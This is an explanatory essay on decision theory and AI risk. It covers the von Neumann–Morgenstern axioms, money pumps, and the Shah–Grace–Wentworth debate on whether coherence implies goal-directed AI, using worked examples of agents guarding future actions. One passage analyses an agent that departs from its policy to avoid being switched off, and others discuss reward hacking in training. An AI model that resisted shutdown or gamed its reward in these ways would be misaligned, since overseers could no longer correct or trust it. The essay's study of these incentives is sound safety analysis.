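# Utility over acts, histories and outcomes: which agents have goals

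## What does a utility function rank, and why does it matter?

In decision theory, the study of rational choice, a utility function assigns numbers to the things an agent ranks, with higher numbers for the things it prefers. An agent is an expected utility maximizer if, for some utility function, it always chooses an option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The agent may be a person, an animal, a company or a machine. Economists use these ideas to model buyers and investors, and philosophers use them to work out what it means for preferences to be consistent. Since about 2007, writers on the risks of advanced AI have also used them to predict how a very capable AI system would behave.

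Those predictions depend on what the agent ranks, which the definitions don't specify. It might rank states of the world a year from now, whole courses of events, or only its own next movement. An agent that cares about next year's world will usually have reason to plan ahead and gather resources. One that cares only about its next movement may have no such reason, even though both can maximize expected utility perfectly.

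### Preference, lotteries and the four axioms

To prefer one option to another is to consider it more desirable or more worth choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers that increase from Amsterdam to Bangkok to Cardiff represent this ranking, such as 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 100. The ranking alone therefore doesn't show how much better the traveller considers Cardiff.

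We can measure utilities using lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. Suppose the traveller can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that leads to Cardiff if she wins and Amsterdam if she loses, and she doesn't mind which she gets when her chance of winning is three quarters. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok's utility equals the expected utility of the lottery, which is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = 0.75. We can use these utilities to predict her other choices. She would take a lottery with an 80 percent chance of Cardiff over Bangkok, because its expected utility is 0.8, but she would choose Bangkok over a lottery with a 50 percent chance. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would work equally well, since 4 is three quarters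 of the way from 1 to 5.

All this assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed exactly which preferences allow that treatment. In a modern statement their axioms are:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent holds at least one to be as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent holds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then it holds C at least as good as A.
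- Continuity: if the agent ranks B between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if the agent holds B at least as good as A, it keeps that order when the same chance of some third thing dilutes both.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function over outcomes for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from its zero point and unit. The proof generalizes the holiday example. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets 1. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between each outcome in between and some lottery over those two, and the chance of the best outcome in that lottery is the outcome's utility. Independence lets us replace each prize in a complicated lottery with its matching lottery,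 which leaves only an overall chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. This overall chance equals the original lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers it to be higher.

In the debates that follow, coherence means satisfying axioms like these. Philosophers have disputed each of them. Continuity, for instance, implies that a person would accept some small enough risk of death for ten dollars. Many people deny this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would presumably take the small risk of death involved in crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

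### States, histories and policies

The proof works for any kind of outcome, provided the agent has preferences among lotteries over outcomes. The early theory dealt mostly with sums of money, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), most contemporary authors let an outcome include any fact about the decision-maker's situation that matters to her, so a full description covers the entire world in which she finds herself. An outcome can also include how it came about, so someone who minds lying can count having lied as part of the outcome of every act that involves a lie.

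The main things an agent might rank are world-states, histories and policies, which a trip to Paris can illustrate. A world-state is the condition of the world at a single moment, such as Friday evening, when the traveller is in Paris with less money in the bank than on Thursday. A history, or trajectory, is a complete course of events, including the agent's own acts. Here it includes the packing, the flight out, three days of museums, the flight home and everything else that happens. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does after every possible course of events so far. The traveller's policy might be to board the plane if it leaves, to take the train if the airline cancels, and to come home early if a parent falls ill.

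Two travellers with different policies can live through the same history. Suppose only one of them would take the train if the plane didn't leave on time. If it does leave on time, their histories can be the same. Two different histories can also end in the same world-state, or nearly the same one. A month after a trip to Paris, a traveller might be at home with as much money in the bank as if she had stayed at home and spent the fare on a new coat. Someone who ranks only final world-states would be nearly indifferent between the two months, while someone who ranks histories may care a great deal which one happens, because only one includes the trip to Paris.

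### The money pump

The best-known argument that preferences should satisfy the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards. In the example from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), someone prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. If she starts with an apple, she will pay a penny to swap it for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. She ends up with an apple again, but three pennies poorer. Since she would rather have any of these fruits than nothing, and pennies buy fruit, she has lost something she wants and gained nothing. In the version in the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the agent pays only for the last swap, which is enough to produce the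 loss.

Her preferences violate transitivity, so no utility function fits them. The apple would need a higher number than the pear, the pear a higher number than the quince, and the quince a higher number than the apple.

People who violate the independence axiom can also be money-pumped. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but would rather have a 9 percent chance of $5 million than a 10 percent chance of $1 million. These preferences together violate the axiom, because the second choice is the first with every chance of a prize cut to a tenth. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the online reference work Arbital, describes how someone with these preferences could lose money. A switch determines whether she plays for the 10 percent chance of $1 million or the 9 percent chance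 of $5 million, and she pays a penny to move it to the $5 million side. The roll of a ten-sided die then either ends the game or leaves her to choose between a certain $1 million and a 90 percent chance of $5 million. If the game goes on, she pays another penny to move the switch back.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem contains nothing about exploitation or loss. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* criticizes AI safety writers for having for years cited as a theorem the claim that any agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to throw away something it values. Only money-pump arguments connect the axioms to such losses, and those arguments need substantive assumptions about how the agent handles a sequence of offers.

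The essay's strongest challenge is to completeness. A person may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album, and may still be unable to if someone adds a dollar to the egg. If she were indifferent between the two, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. Her preferences are therefore incomplete, so no utility function represents them. Yet she can avoid every money pump that exploits this incompleteness if she never accepts an option she likes less than one she has already turned down.

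Money pump arguments also depend on what counts as ending up where one began. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) imagines an airline that sells a traveller a ticket to Paris and then a ticket home, and claims to have money-pumped her for two fares. The traveller doesn't mind, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris and then come home.

### How the dispute arose

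The computer scientist Steve Omohundro seems to have been the first to use money pumps in arguments about AI. He argued in 2007 that agents can be exploited unless they maximize expected utility. Yudkowsky's page for Arbital develops the argument with a variant of one of Omohundro's examples. An agent in Berkeley prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. It pays $50 for a taxi to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose, and $50 to return to Berkeley, so it has spent $150 to end up where it started.

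People can see the waste without knowing any decision theory. The agent may notice it and change its behaviour, its programmers may correct it, or a training process that rewards results may remove it. Yudkowsky concluded that a sufficiently optimized agent will already have lost any inconsistency that is simple enough for humans to foresee and wasteful enough to matter. Such an agent should look to humans like an expected utility maximizer. He allowed for exceptions, including unfamiliar designs of mind, some unknown theory of choice better than expected utility, and a powerful system that runs fixed algorithms on enormous computing power and cannot alter itself.

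None of this determines what the agent will want. Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), uses the example of someone choosing among three pizza toppings. The toppings can be ranked in six consistent orders. Any of the six protects the person from paying for a series of trades that ends with the pizza they started with, so consistency gives no reason to favour onions over pineapple.

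Others drew larger conclusions about AI risk. Grace, writing for AI Impacts, reconstructs their argument as follows. An agent does best by assigning consistent numerical values to whatever it cares about and maximizing their expected sum, so advanced AI will do this, at least roughly. Maximizing expected utility is much the same as being goal-directed, which here means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Highly intelligent goal-directed agents are dangerous because they will probably be better than humans at getting what they want, which may not be what humans want.

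In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that maximizing expected utility doesn't imply having goals, because any behaviour fits some utility function. Grace replied in 2021 that a perfectly coherent agent could indeed pursue nothing recognizable as a goal, but that pressure towards coherence would still make goal-directed behaviour more likely.

### A creature that twitches

Grace explains Shah's objection with the example of a creature that just twitches around on the ground. An observer who insists that it is maximizing utility can give several descriptions of what it wants.

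An act-based utility function depends only on whether the agent does a specified act in its present situation, regardless of what follows. For example, a creature might want only to make the right twitch at each moment, where the right twitch depends on everything that has happened in the world up to then.

The creature might instead care about how the world goes, and happen to want the exact history now taking place, including this series of twitches. Exact-history utility is high for one fully specified history and equally low for every other. To such a creature, a universe that differed from the favoured one by a single twitch would be as bad as one in which the sun went out.

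Or the creature may be indifferent among all outcomes. Its utility function then assigns them all the same value, so twitching is as good as anything else it could do. It too maximizes expected utility, but only because any action would.

Ordinary wanting looks different from all of these. A person who wants to be in Paris by Friday is content to go by plane, train or a friend's car, and does not much mind the weather on the way. Her utility is outcome-based, meaning that it depends on some feature of the later world that many different histories could bring about.

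The twitching creature maximizes something under each of the three descriptions. If that is enough for it to have a goal, then everything that behaves in any way has a goal. Most behaviour threatens no one, so, as Grace objects, a notion of goal-directedness that fits every behaviour cannot imply a danger from AI. If none of the three descriptions describes a goal, then even a proof that advanced AI will maximize expected utility would leave open whether it will pursue anything. Anyone who expects such a system to compete with humans for control of the world would then need a further reason to think it will care about outcomes in the way the traveller cares about Paris.

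## Can any behaviour be described as maximizing utility?

Shah supports the claim that any behaviour fits some utility function by taking an agent's whole policy, however strange, and constructing from it a utility function that the policy maximizes.

### Shah's construction

Let h stand for a history up to the present, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far, and let a stand for an act it could do now. Shah's utility function is:

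U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes act a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent gets this score at each step, and its utility for the whole run is the sum of these scores. If the twitching creature's policy is to twitch its left leg after one history and its right leg after another, it gets a point for each of those twitches and nothing for any other movement. The function is act-based because the score at each step depends only on what the agent does at that step.

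Suppose that the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, say ten. No step can earn more than 1 point, so no policy can earn more than 10. The agent's own policy earns 1 point at every step, since the act that earns the point is by definition the one the policy takes. It therefore always earns 10, which is the maximum total. This holds even if chance events change which histories the agent lives through, because the policy has an act for each history, and that act always earns the point.

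Most other policies do worse. If a policy has some chance of reaching a history after which it acts differently from the agent's policy, it has some chance of losing a point, so its expected total is below 10. The remaining policies tie because they differ from the agent's only after histories that never occur.

So far, the policy has picked one definite act after each history. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a paper on AI systems that exploit flaws in their rewards, proves a similar result that also covers agents that act at random. A reward here is a score for a single step, like U(h, a). The paper's reward function gives 0 for any act that the policy has some chance of taking in the current situation and −1 for any other act. The policy never incurs the penalty, so its total is 0, the highest possible.

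Random policies, however, produce more ties. A creature that tosses a coin to choose between twitching left and twitching right gets 0, but so does a creature that always twitches left. If a creature has some chance of making every movement available to it, no movement is penalized and the utility function is constant.

We have to know the policy before we can write any of these functions down, so they can't help us predict a twitch we didn't already know about.

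### Utility over complete histories

The twitching creature's other two descriptions are also easy to write as formulas. Let H stand for a complete history, from the first step to the last, and let H* be the favoured one. Exact-history utility is:

V(H) = 1 if H is H*, and 0 otherwise.

In a world without chance, a policy leads to a single history, which we can take as H*. In a world with chance, it may lead to any of several histories, and chance events can make H* impossible. If H* includes a dry Tuesday and it rains on Tuesday, the agent scores 0 whatever it does next. Its policy still counts as maximizing utility, but only because all its remaining options are equally good. A closer fit gives 1 to every complete history that the policy allows and 0 to the rest. The policy then scores 1 for certain, and any policy that might depart from it has a lower expected score.

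Shah noted that others had given his construction before, and he linked to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which proposes training AI systems on rewards learned from human feedback. Its version starts from the set of histories in which a system behaves as its user intends. Every few steps, the system gets a reward if and only if its history so far belongs to this set. This is closer to the formula that gives 1 to every allowed history than to U(h, a), because the reward depends on everything the agent has done and not only on its latest act.

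Leike and colleagues argued that if any history in the set is achievable, some reward function will make an optimal agent behave as intended, so the search for one isn't hopeless. They added that practical difficulties remain. A learned model of the reward may be unable to represent the right function, may need too much data to learn it, or may generalize badly to new situations.

Constant utility has the simplest formula, W(H) = c for every H, where c is any fixed number.

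### A two-step world

We can compare the three formulas in a world where an agent acts twice, choosing L or R each time, and nothing else happens. The four complete histories are LL, LR, RL and RR. Suppose the agent's policy is to choose L and then R, though it would choose L second if it had chosen R first. The policy produces LR, which we take as the favoured history. For constant utility, we set c to 0.

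| History | Act-based utility | Exact-history utility | Constant utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LR | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 0 |
| RL | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| RR | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The history RL earns a point under act-based utility because the policy takes L after R. The agent misses the point for its first act but can still earn one for its second.

No history scores higher than LR in any column, so all three functions fit what the agent does. They differ in how many other policies they fit. This world has eight deterministic policies, since there are two options for the first act, two for the act after L and two for the act after R. All eight maximize constant utility. Only two of them lead to LR and so get the top score under the other functions. One is the agent's own policy, and the other differs only in that it would choose R after R.

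Those two policies produce different behaviour only if the agent slips. Suppose it is about to choose L but accidentally chooses R. It can no longer bring about LR. Under act-based utility it still has a best option, because RL scores 1 and RR scores 0. Under exact-history utility both now score 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Under constant utility it had no reason to prefer any option even before the slip. If the agent always returns to its policy after a slip, only the act-based function explains why.

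### When someone may switch the agent off

The proof for U(h, a) assumed that the agent acts for a fixed number of steps. David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on reward modeling, pointed out in a comment to Shah that the formula can fail without this assumption, because an agent might depart from its policy to keep running and collect more points.

Suppose an agent could act for ten steps, but someone will switch it off after step 3 unless it has departed from its policy once by then. It earns 3 points if it always follows the policy, and 9 if it departs once in those first three steps and then returns to the policy. An agent that maximized the total would depart, so the policy no longer maximizes the function we built from it.

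Krueger's repair gives an agent 0 at the step where it first departs from the policy and at every later step. Departing at step 3 then earns only 2 points, and departing earlier earns fewer, so following the policy is best, with 3 points. The repair works in general because any other policy earns the same points as the agent's own until the two first differ. At that step, the agent's own policy earns a point, while the other earns nothing from then on.

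Shah agreed, and said he had been assuming an agent that acts for ever, for which either version works. Strictly, this also requires a way to compare infinite totals, since an agent that earns a point per step for ever has an infinite total even if it misses one. The usual method is discounting, which gives each step a little less weight than the one before. If each step counts for 90 percent as much as the last, following the policy for ever is worth 10 points, and departing from it only at the first step is worth 9.

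However, if an agent in the two-step world chooses R by mistake, the repaired function scores both RL and RR 0. The agent then has no reason to prefer either second act, as with exact-history utility.

The penalties in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* avoid both problems. In the switch-off example, following the policy scores 0 and departing once scores −1. After a slip in the two-step world, RL scores −1 and RR scores −2, so the agent still has reason to return to its policy. For a deterministic policy, the penalty at each step is U(h, a) − 1. Subtracting 1 at each step lowers every total by the same amount if the number of steps is fixed, so the ranking stays the same. When the agent can affect how long it runs, the subtraction removes the reward for running longer.

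### From utility to goals

Shah's conclusion about goals also requires the premise that not all behaviour is goal-directed. The reply *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the resulting argument as technically sound but objects that it leaves out an important connection between coherence and goals.

Shah had no formal definition of goal-directed behaviour, so he relied on examples and intuition to show that some behaviour isn't goal-directed. He described a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the same action and an agent that follows a random policy. None of them seems to be pursuing a goal, and there is no obvious way to exploit them.

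Shah also thought that such agents could in principle be intelligent. One might predict the future accurately and work out how to bring about various results, without any of this affecting what it does. He granted that nobody would build such an agent, but that is an empirical claim about the people who build AI systems and doesn't follow from the theorem.

Shah made a similar reply to the argument that maximizing a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. If a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, one slight error would be to give 1 instead of 0 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe, which would not be catastrophic. The argument is more plausible for functions that are wrong about something broad, such as whether people care about their experiences reflecting reality. Shah thought these were a special group of utility functions, the ones that would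 make an agent goal-directed.

### Why the axioms add so little

According to Shah, the theorem's four axioms rule out no policy because most of them concern lotteries. In a deterministic world, each policy leads to one history, and an agent that knows which one doesn't need probabilities. The main remaining requirement is that its preferences among histories be transitive. If we see only that the agent brings about one history when it could have brought about others, we can meet this requirement by ranking that history above the rest.

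Shah later used this to argue against anyone who expects the theorem to show that AI is dangerous. If an advanced AI would be dangerous in our world, it should also be dangerous in a deterministic world that it can predict perfectly. In that world, the theorem implies only that the AI's preferences are transitive. He doubted that anyone could show from transitivity alone that the AI would cause a catastrophe.

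He suggested thinking of the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so we might need a list of 45 answers to describe every choice between two of them. If the agent's preferences are transitive, a ranking of the ten is enough. Adding lotteries makes the number of possible choices infinite, but if the agent satisfies the axioms, ten numbers, one for each outcome, describe them all. The axioms allow any ten numbers, so we can't use the theorem to work out which outcomes an AI gives high numbers, and whether the AI is dangerous depends mainly on that.

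Some readers objected that Yudkowsky had never meant preferences over histories. His examples concern states, such as being in San Francisco or having a certain pizza. If utility can depend only on states, and the states contain no record of what the agent did, Shah's construction doesn't work.

Suppose that in the two-step world, L and R are steps to the left and right along a line, so that LR and RL both end where the agent began. A utility function that depends only on the final position must give them the same score, so it can't fit an agent that strictly prefers LR to RL. It can still fit an agent that happens to choose LR, for instance by giving the starting point the highest utility. This restriction therefore rules out some preferences, but it doesn't rule out any single run of behaviour, because a utility function that gives every final position the same score fits any run.

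Shah accepted that the objection describes what Yudkowsky probably intended. He replied that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to both states and histories, so anyone who assumes an AI will care about states needs a reason from outside the theorem. He also doubted that states would be enough unless they were described very coarsely, using only the features humans care about.

About a year after publishing the argument, Shah wrote that it limits which arguments for AI risk are valid. It doesn't show that AI is safe, and he thought people probably would build goal-directed systems. In a later reply to Grace, he agreed that coherence arguments can lead to the familiar worries if we assume that an agent cares about things and that what it cares about is fairly simple. But he rejected the step from "this system is superintelligent" to "this system cares about something" when the only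 support for it is a theorem about rational choice.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thought it misleading to claim that all behaviour can count as maximizing expected utility. In his view, the claim holds only if we choose an uninteresting notion of outcomes, such as entire histories. With more ordinary outcomes and resources, coherence theorems imply predictions that could turn out to be false. His example was the bacterium E. coli, which has to use limited resources efficiently as it swims in search of food. A theorem about efficient choice might lead us to predict its swimming wrongly, and we would learn something from the error.

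Wentworth added that the argument from histories works less well once we know an agent's full counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would do in situations that don't arise. He thought we can often find this out in practice.

Whether this weakens Shah's argument depends on the kind of situation. A policy already covers many situations that don't arise. In the two-step world, it includes what the agent would do after R, although the agent never chooses R first unless it slips. Learning what the agent would do there doesn't count against the act-based function, which uses the whole policy and gives a point for the right act after every history. But it does show a weakness in the exact-history function, which would fit the agent equally well whatever the agent did after R.

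Choices among complete histories are a harder test. Suppose we could offer the agent a choice between any two of the four histories, and found that it strictly prefers LR to LL, LL to RR, and RR to LR. No utility function over the four histories fits these preferences, because they form a cycle. Choices between lotteries could also show that the agent violates independence, for example if it prefers LR to LL but prefers a coin toss between LL and RR to a coin toss between LR and RR. We would see none of this in the two-step world, because the agent would just choose L and then R.

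So Wentworth is right about an agent whose preferences among a fixed set of outcomes we can discover. But we could still describe an agent that chooses in a circle as maximizing utility in two ways. We could count the same history as a different outcome depending on what the alternative was. Or, if we know only what the agent picks, and not that it strictly prefers what it picks, we could assign every outcome the same utility.

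Shah conceded that expected utility maximization has content once we know an agent's counterfactual behaviour. He replied that he was objecting to an argument that starts without that knowledge, assumes only that some future AI will be intelligent or coherent, and concludes that it will be dangerous. He asked how anyone could predict from that assumption what the AI would do in particular situations. He had no objection to examining an actual system to work out how coherent and goal-directed it is, but he considered that a different argument. He offered to change his title to claim only that coherence arguments don't imply AI risk, which he thought would leave the essay much as it was.

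Wentworth called this a fair answer, and the two largely agreed from then on. His remaining complaint was that many of the essay's readers had concluded that coherence arguments are much harder to apply to real systems than they are.

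## Do the descriptions still agree when something interferes?

As long as nothing interferes, an observer can't tell Grace's three descriptions of the twitching creature apart, because the same twitches maximize all three utility functions. With interference, the descriptions can predict different behavior. In the two-step world, only the act-based function gave the agent a reason to return to its policy after a slip. That slip came without warning. An agent that foresees interference must also decide whether to do anything about it beforehand, and its decision depends heavily on what its utility function is defined over.

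### Ten movements and a guard

Suppose a creature has a script of ten movements, one for each of ten steps. At each step there is a 20 percent chance that a gust of wind spoils the movement, whatever happened at the other steps. The creature can put up a guard at the first step instead of making the first movement. The guard isn't in the script, but it always works, and it protects the other nine movements completely. The creature knows all this.

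The table gives the expected utility of each option for six utility functions. The rows use different scales, so values can be compared only within a row.

| What the utility function counts | Without the guard | With the guard | Does the agent put it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact scripted history | 0.107 | 0 | No |
| The present movement only | 0.8 | 0 | No |
| Correct movements, summed over time | 8 | 9 | Yes |
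| Whether at least eight movements are correct | 0.678 | 1 | Yes |
| Correct choices, summed over time | 10 | 9 | No |
| Nothing (constant utility) | 0 | 0 | Either |

With exact-history utility, all ten movements have to succeed. The chance of that is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.107. The guard would make nine of the movements certain, but a history that begins with putting up a guard isn't the favoured one, so it scores 0 however well the rest goes. The agent therefore doesn't put up the guard and accepts an almost 90 percent chance of failure.

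An agent that counts only its present movement has a 0.8 chance of getting the first movement right if it attempts it, and no chance if it puts up the guard instead. It ignores the other nine movements, so it doesn't put up the guard. At the second step it will care about the second movement, but by then it is too late to do so.

The answer changes when the agent adds up its correct movements over time. Without the guard, it expects 10 × 0.8 = 8 correct movements. With the guard, it gives up one movement and makes the other nine correctly for certain, so it uses the guard. If the wind spoiled only 5 percent of movements, the agent would expect 9.5 correct movements without the guard and wouldn't use it. The guard is worth a step only when the chance of a spoilt movement is above 10 percent.

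The agent that wants at least eight correct movements also puts up the guard. Without it, the chance of at least eight is 0.6778 (0.1074 for exactly ten, 0.2684 for nine and 0.3020 for eight). With it, the agent is certain to make nine correct movements.

Shah's function U(h, a) belongs in the row for correct choices because it rewards what the agent picks, which wind can't change. If the creature signals its leg to twitch left, it earns its point whatever the leg does. Ten correct choices earn 10 points, and using one of them to put up the guard leaves only 9. So an agent can add up its score over the whole future and still have no reason to protect itself from the wind.

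An agent has a reason to put up the guard here if it meets two conditions. Its utility must depend on something after the present step that the wind can spoil, and it must be able to give up the first movement without losing all its utility. Agents that count only the present movement or only their own choices fail the first condition, and the exact-history agent fails the second.

An agent can also fall between counting only the present step and counting all ten equally, by giving each step a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before. Putting up the guard lowers its chance of success by 0.8 at the first step and raises it by 0.2 at each later one. The agent will therefore put up the guard only if the later steps together count for more than four times as much as the first, which requires a fraction above about 0.83. An agent with a fraction of 0.8 gives some weight to the future but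 still leaves the guard down, as an agent that counts only the present step would.

### Why an exact history leaves no choice of means

The exact-history agent would ignore any other precaution that isn't in its script, for the same reason. If what has happened so far doesn't match the favoured history, every option scores 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer one. If it does match, the favoured history contains exactly one next act, and every other act is certain to score 0. The agent therefore takes that act as long as the favoured history has any chance at all. Even if the wind spoiled 99 percent of movements, the agent would start on the first movement and leave the guard where it was.

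A means is something an agent does for the sake of something else, and the agent will drop it if another way works better. The exact-history agent has no means to choose between, because every act it performs is part of what it wants. If its favoured history happened to begin with putting up the guard, it would put the guard up and look prudent. But it would do the same on a day without wind, and it would refuse a better guard that took a different movement to put up. The agent that adds up correct movements would neither put up the guard on a windless day nor refuse the better one.

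The psychologist William James drew a similar contrast in 1890, in a passage that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* reproduces. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for ever and never go round it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds some other way to reach her. James wrote that the filings' path is fixed, but "with the lover it is the end which is fixed". If Romeo instead wanted one exact history, in which he walks to Juliet in a straight line, the wall would make that history impossible, and he would have no reason to climb the wall or to press against it.

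This argument depends on counting the agent's own acts as part of a history. Suppose the creature wants nine exact movements at steps two to ten and doesn't care what it does at step one. Without the guard, its chance of success is 0.8 to the ninth power, or about 0.134. With the guard, it is 1. Leaving one step free makes the guard a means, because histories that differ only at that step now satisfy the creature equally well. Likewise, someone who wants one exact painting, down to the last brush mark, can choose among brushes and ladders if they care only about the painting.

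We can therefore distinguish an agent's means from its ends only when more than one history would satisfy it, as with the traveller who wants to be in Paris by Friday.

### Valuing histories by their closeness to the favourite

An agent can have a single favourite history and still steer, if it also ranks the others by how close they come.

One way to do this is to accept any history with at least k correct movements out of ten. If k is 10, the agent is the exact-history agent. If k is 9, its chance of success is 0.376 without the guard and 1 with it, so tolerating a single miss reverses its decision. The guard raises the chance of success for every k from 9 down to 1, which gives the agent some reason to protect its movements, though when k is 1 the increase is only about one in ten million. If k is 0, every history is acceptable and the utility function is constant. Exact-history utility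 and constant utility are therefore the two ends of one range.

A more gradual way is to score each history by the number of steps at which it matches the favourite. This is the same as counting correct movements, so the agent puts up the guard, because its expected score is 9 with the guard and 8 without. On a day without wind, it would behave exactly like the exact-history agent. The two also differ once the wind has spoilt a movement, which has about a two in three chance of happening by halfway through an unguarded run. The exact-history agent then has no reason to prefer any action over another, but the agent that values closeness can still raise its score with each remaining movement.

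The agent's choice also depends on how steeply value falls with distance. Suppose each miss halves the value of a history. With the guard there is exactly one miss, so the agent gets 0.5. Without it, each step multiplies the expected value by 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which leaves 0.349 after ten steps, so the agent puts up the guard. But if each miss divides the value by ten, the expected value is 0.1 with the guard and 0.137 without it. This agent gambles on the full script, as the exact-history agent does, but after a miss it would still try to get the remaining movements right.

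The same differences appear in imitation learning. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, trained a learner with a reward of 1 for copying a demonstrated act in a demonstrated situation and 0 for everything else. Shah's function looks similar, but it rewards some act after every history, so an agent that has strayed can earn reward wherever it is. The SQIL learner can earn reward only in demonstrated situations, so if it has strayed and counts future reward, it has a reason to go back.

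They compared it with ordinary copying, which learns to predict the demonstrator's act in each situation and ignores what follows. In a car-racing game, the two scored about the same from the usual starting position, averaging 698 for the copier and 704 for the learner trained on rewards. They then started the car at right angles to the track, which never happened in the demonstrations. The copier tended to drive straight ahead into the grass and scored −45. The other learner turned sharply through the grass, got back on the road, straightened up and drove on as the demonstrator had, scoring 375.

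That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of caring about the future, because the learner trained on rewards could practise from the unusual position and the copier couldn't. A second experiment comes closer, in which Reddy and colleagues ran their method on a spacecraft-landing game with the weight on future steps set to zero. From the usual start, this lowered the success rate only from 88 to 84 percent. From a position that never appeared in the demonstrations, it lowered the rate from 89 to 41 percent. Ordinary copying succeeded 7 percent of the time from that position, so something other than looking ahead accounts for part of the recovery.

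In a more recent example, Yang, Ren and colleagues (*Stubborn*, 2026) trained a humanoid robot to follow recorded human motions such as dances. At each step, the reward was higher the more closely the robot's joints and body matched the recording. No part of the reward was specifically for getting up after a fall, though a penalty for unwanted contacts may have added some incentive to do so.

Training of this kind often ends a run as soon as the robot strays too far from the recording, so the robot has little chance to learn what to do after a fall. Yang and colleagues ended such a run with a probability of only 0.005 at each step, which left an average of 200 steps, or four seconds, for recovery. They then gave the simulated robot 40 violent pushes during a dance and counted how often it resumed following the recording within 1,000 steps. It succeeded 90 percent of the time by a strict standard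 of closeness and 100 percent by a looser one. A version trained without the random endings succeeded 55 and 62.5 percent of the time by the same standards.

The recording did not include getting up off the floor. The robot learned to get up because it could only follow the recording closely again once it was standing. If it had been rewarded only for matching the whole recording perfectly, it would have had no reason to get up, since one fall would already have ruined the match.

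Closeness also lets an agent give up part of the script. In another version, Yang and colleagues ended a run only after the robot had strayed too far for 200 steps in a row. This robot recovered from 97.5 percent of the pushes by either standard, but it sometimes stood still during a difficult passage of the recording, or skipped the passage and rejoined afterwards. The researchers saw this as a sign of reward hacking, meaning that the robot was exploiting a flaw in its training setup. The creature that gives up its first movement to secure the other nine makes a similar trade, but its utility function favours that trade.

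### Why indifference is fragile

An agent that always maximizes expected utility is indifferent to everything only if its utility is exactly constant. Such an agent seems the safest of all, since nothing that happens could give it a reason to interfere with anyone, but even the slightest preference would end its indifference.

If we add a small preference to an agent with constant utility, W(H) = c, its utility becomes c + ε × v(H), where v is any non-constant function and ε is any positive number, however small. The zero point and unit of utility are arbitrary, so we can subtract c and divide by ε without changing the agent's preferences. This leaves v, so the agent makes the same choices as one that cares only about v.

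Suppose that v counts correct movements and ε is one millionth. The agent then expects a utility of c + 0.000008 without the guard and c + 0.000009 with it. It puts up the guard as reliably as the agent that compared 8 with 9, and it would give up anything for the guard that the other agent would. This is because a preference is weak only relative to an agent's other preferences, and this agent has no others.

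It is harder to change the choice of an agent that has a strong preference of some other kind. If the exact-history agent gets an extra 0.001 points for each correct movement, its expected utility is 0.107 + 0.008 = 0.115 without the guard and 0.009 with it, so it still refuses the guard. It would accept the guard only if the extra preference were worth more than 0.107 per movement.

But once the exact-history agent's favourite history is lost, it is indifferent except for a thousandth of a point, which then decides its choices. Suppose the wind spoils its first movement and it can still put up the guard at the second step. Putting up the guard would guarantee eight movements, while carrying on unprotected would give an expected 7.2, so the agent now puts up the guard it refused one step earlier.

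The argument shows that anyone who relied on indifference to keep a maximizer harmless would have to remove every preference completely, since a very small one is no safer than a large one. It doesn't show that indifferent agents are likely to acquire goals, because the small preference doesn't have to be about the future. If v counts only the present movement, the result is the agent that ignores the guard.

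The argument also works only if the agent always takes the best option, however narrow the margin. Many models of choice are looser. In Reddy and colleagues' method, for instance, a demonstrator is assumed to take better acts more often but not always, with probabilities that depend on the difference in value. In the simplest version of such a model, an agent choosing once between options worth 9 and 8 would take the better one 73 percent of the time. If the difference were a millionth as large, it would take each option about half the time. Such an agent can be nearly indifferent, but it isn't an expected utility maximizer in the strict sense, because it sometimes picks an option that it values less.

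### Would a twitching robot protect its future twitches?

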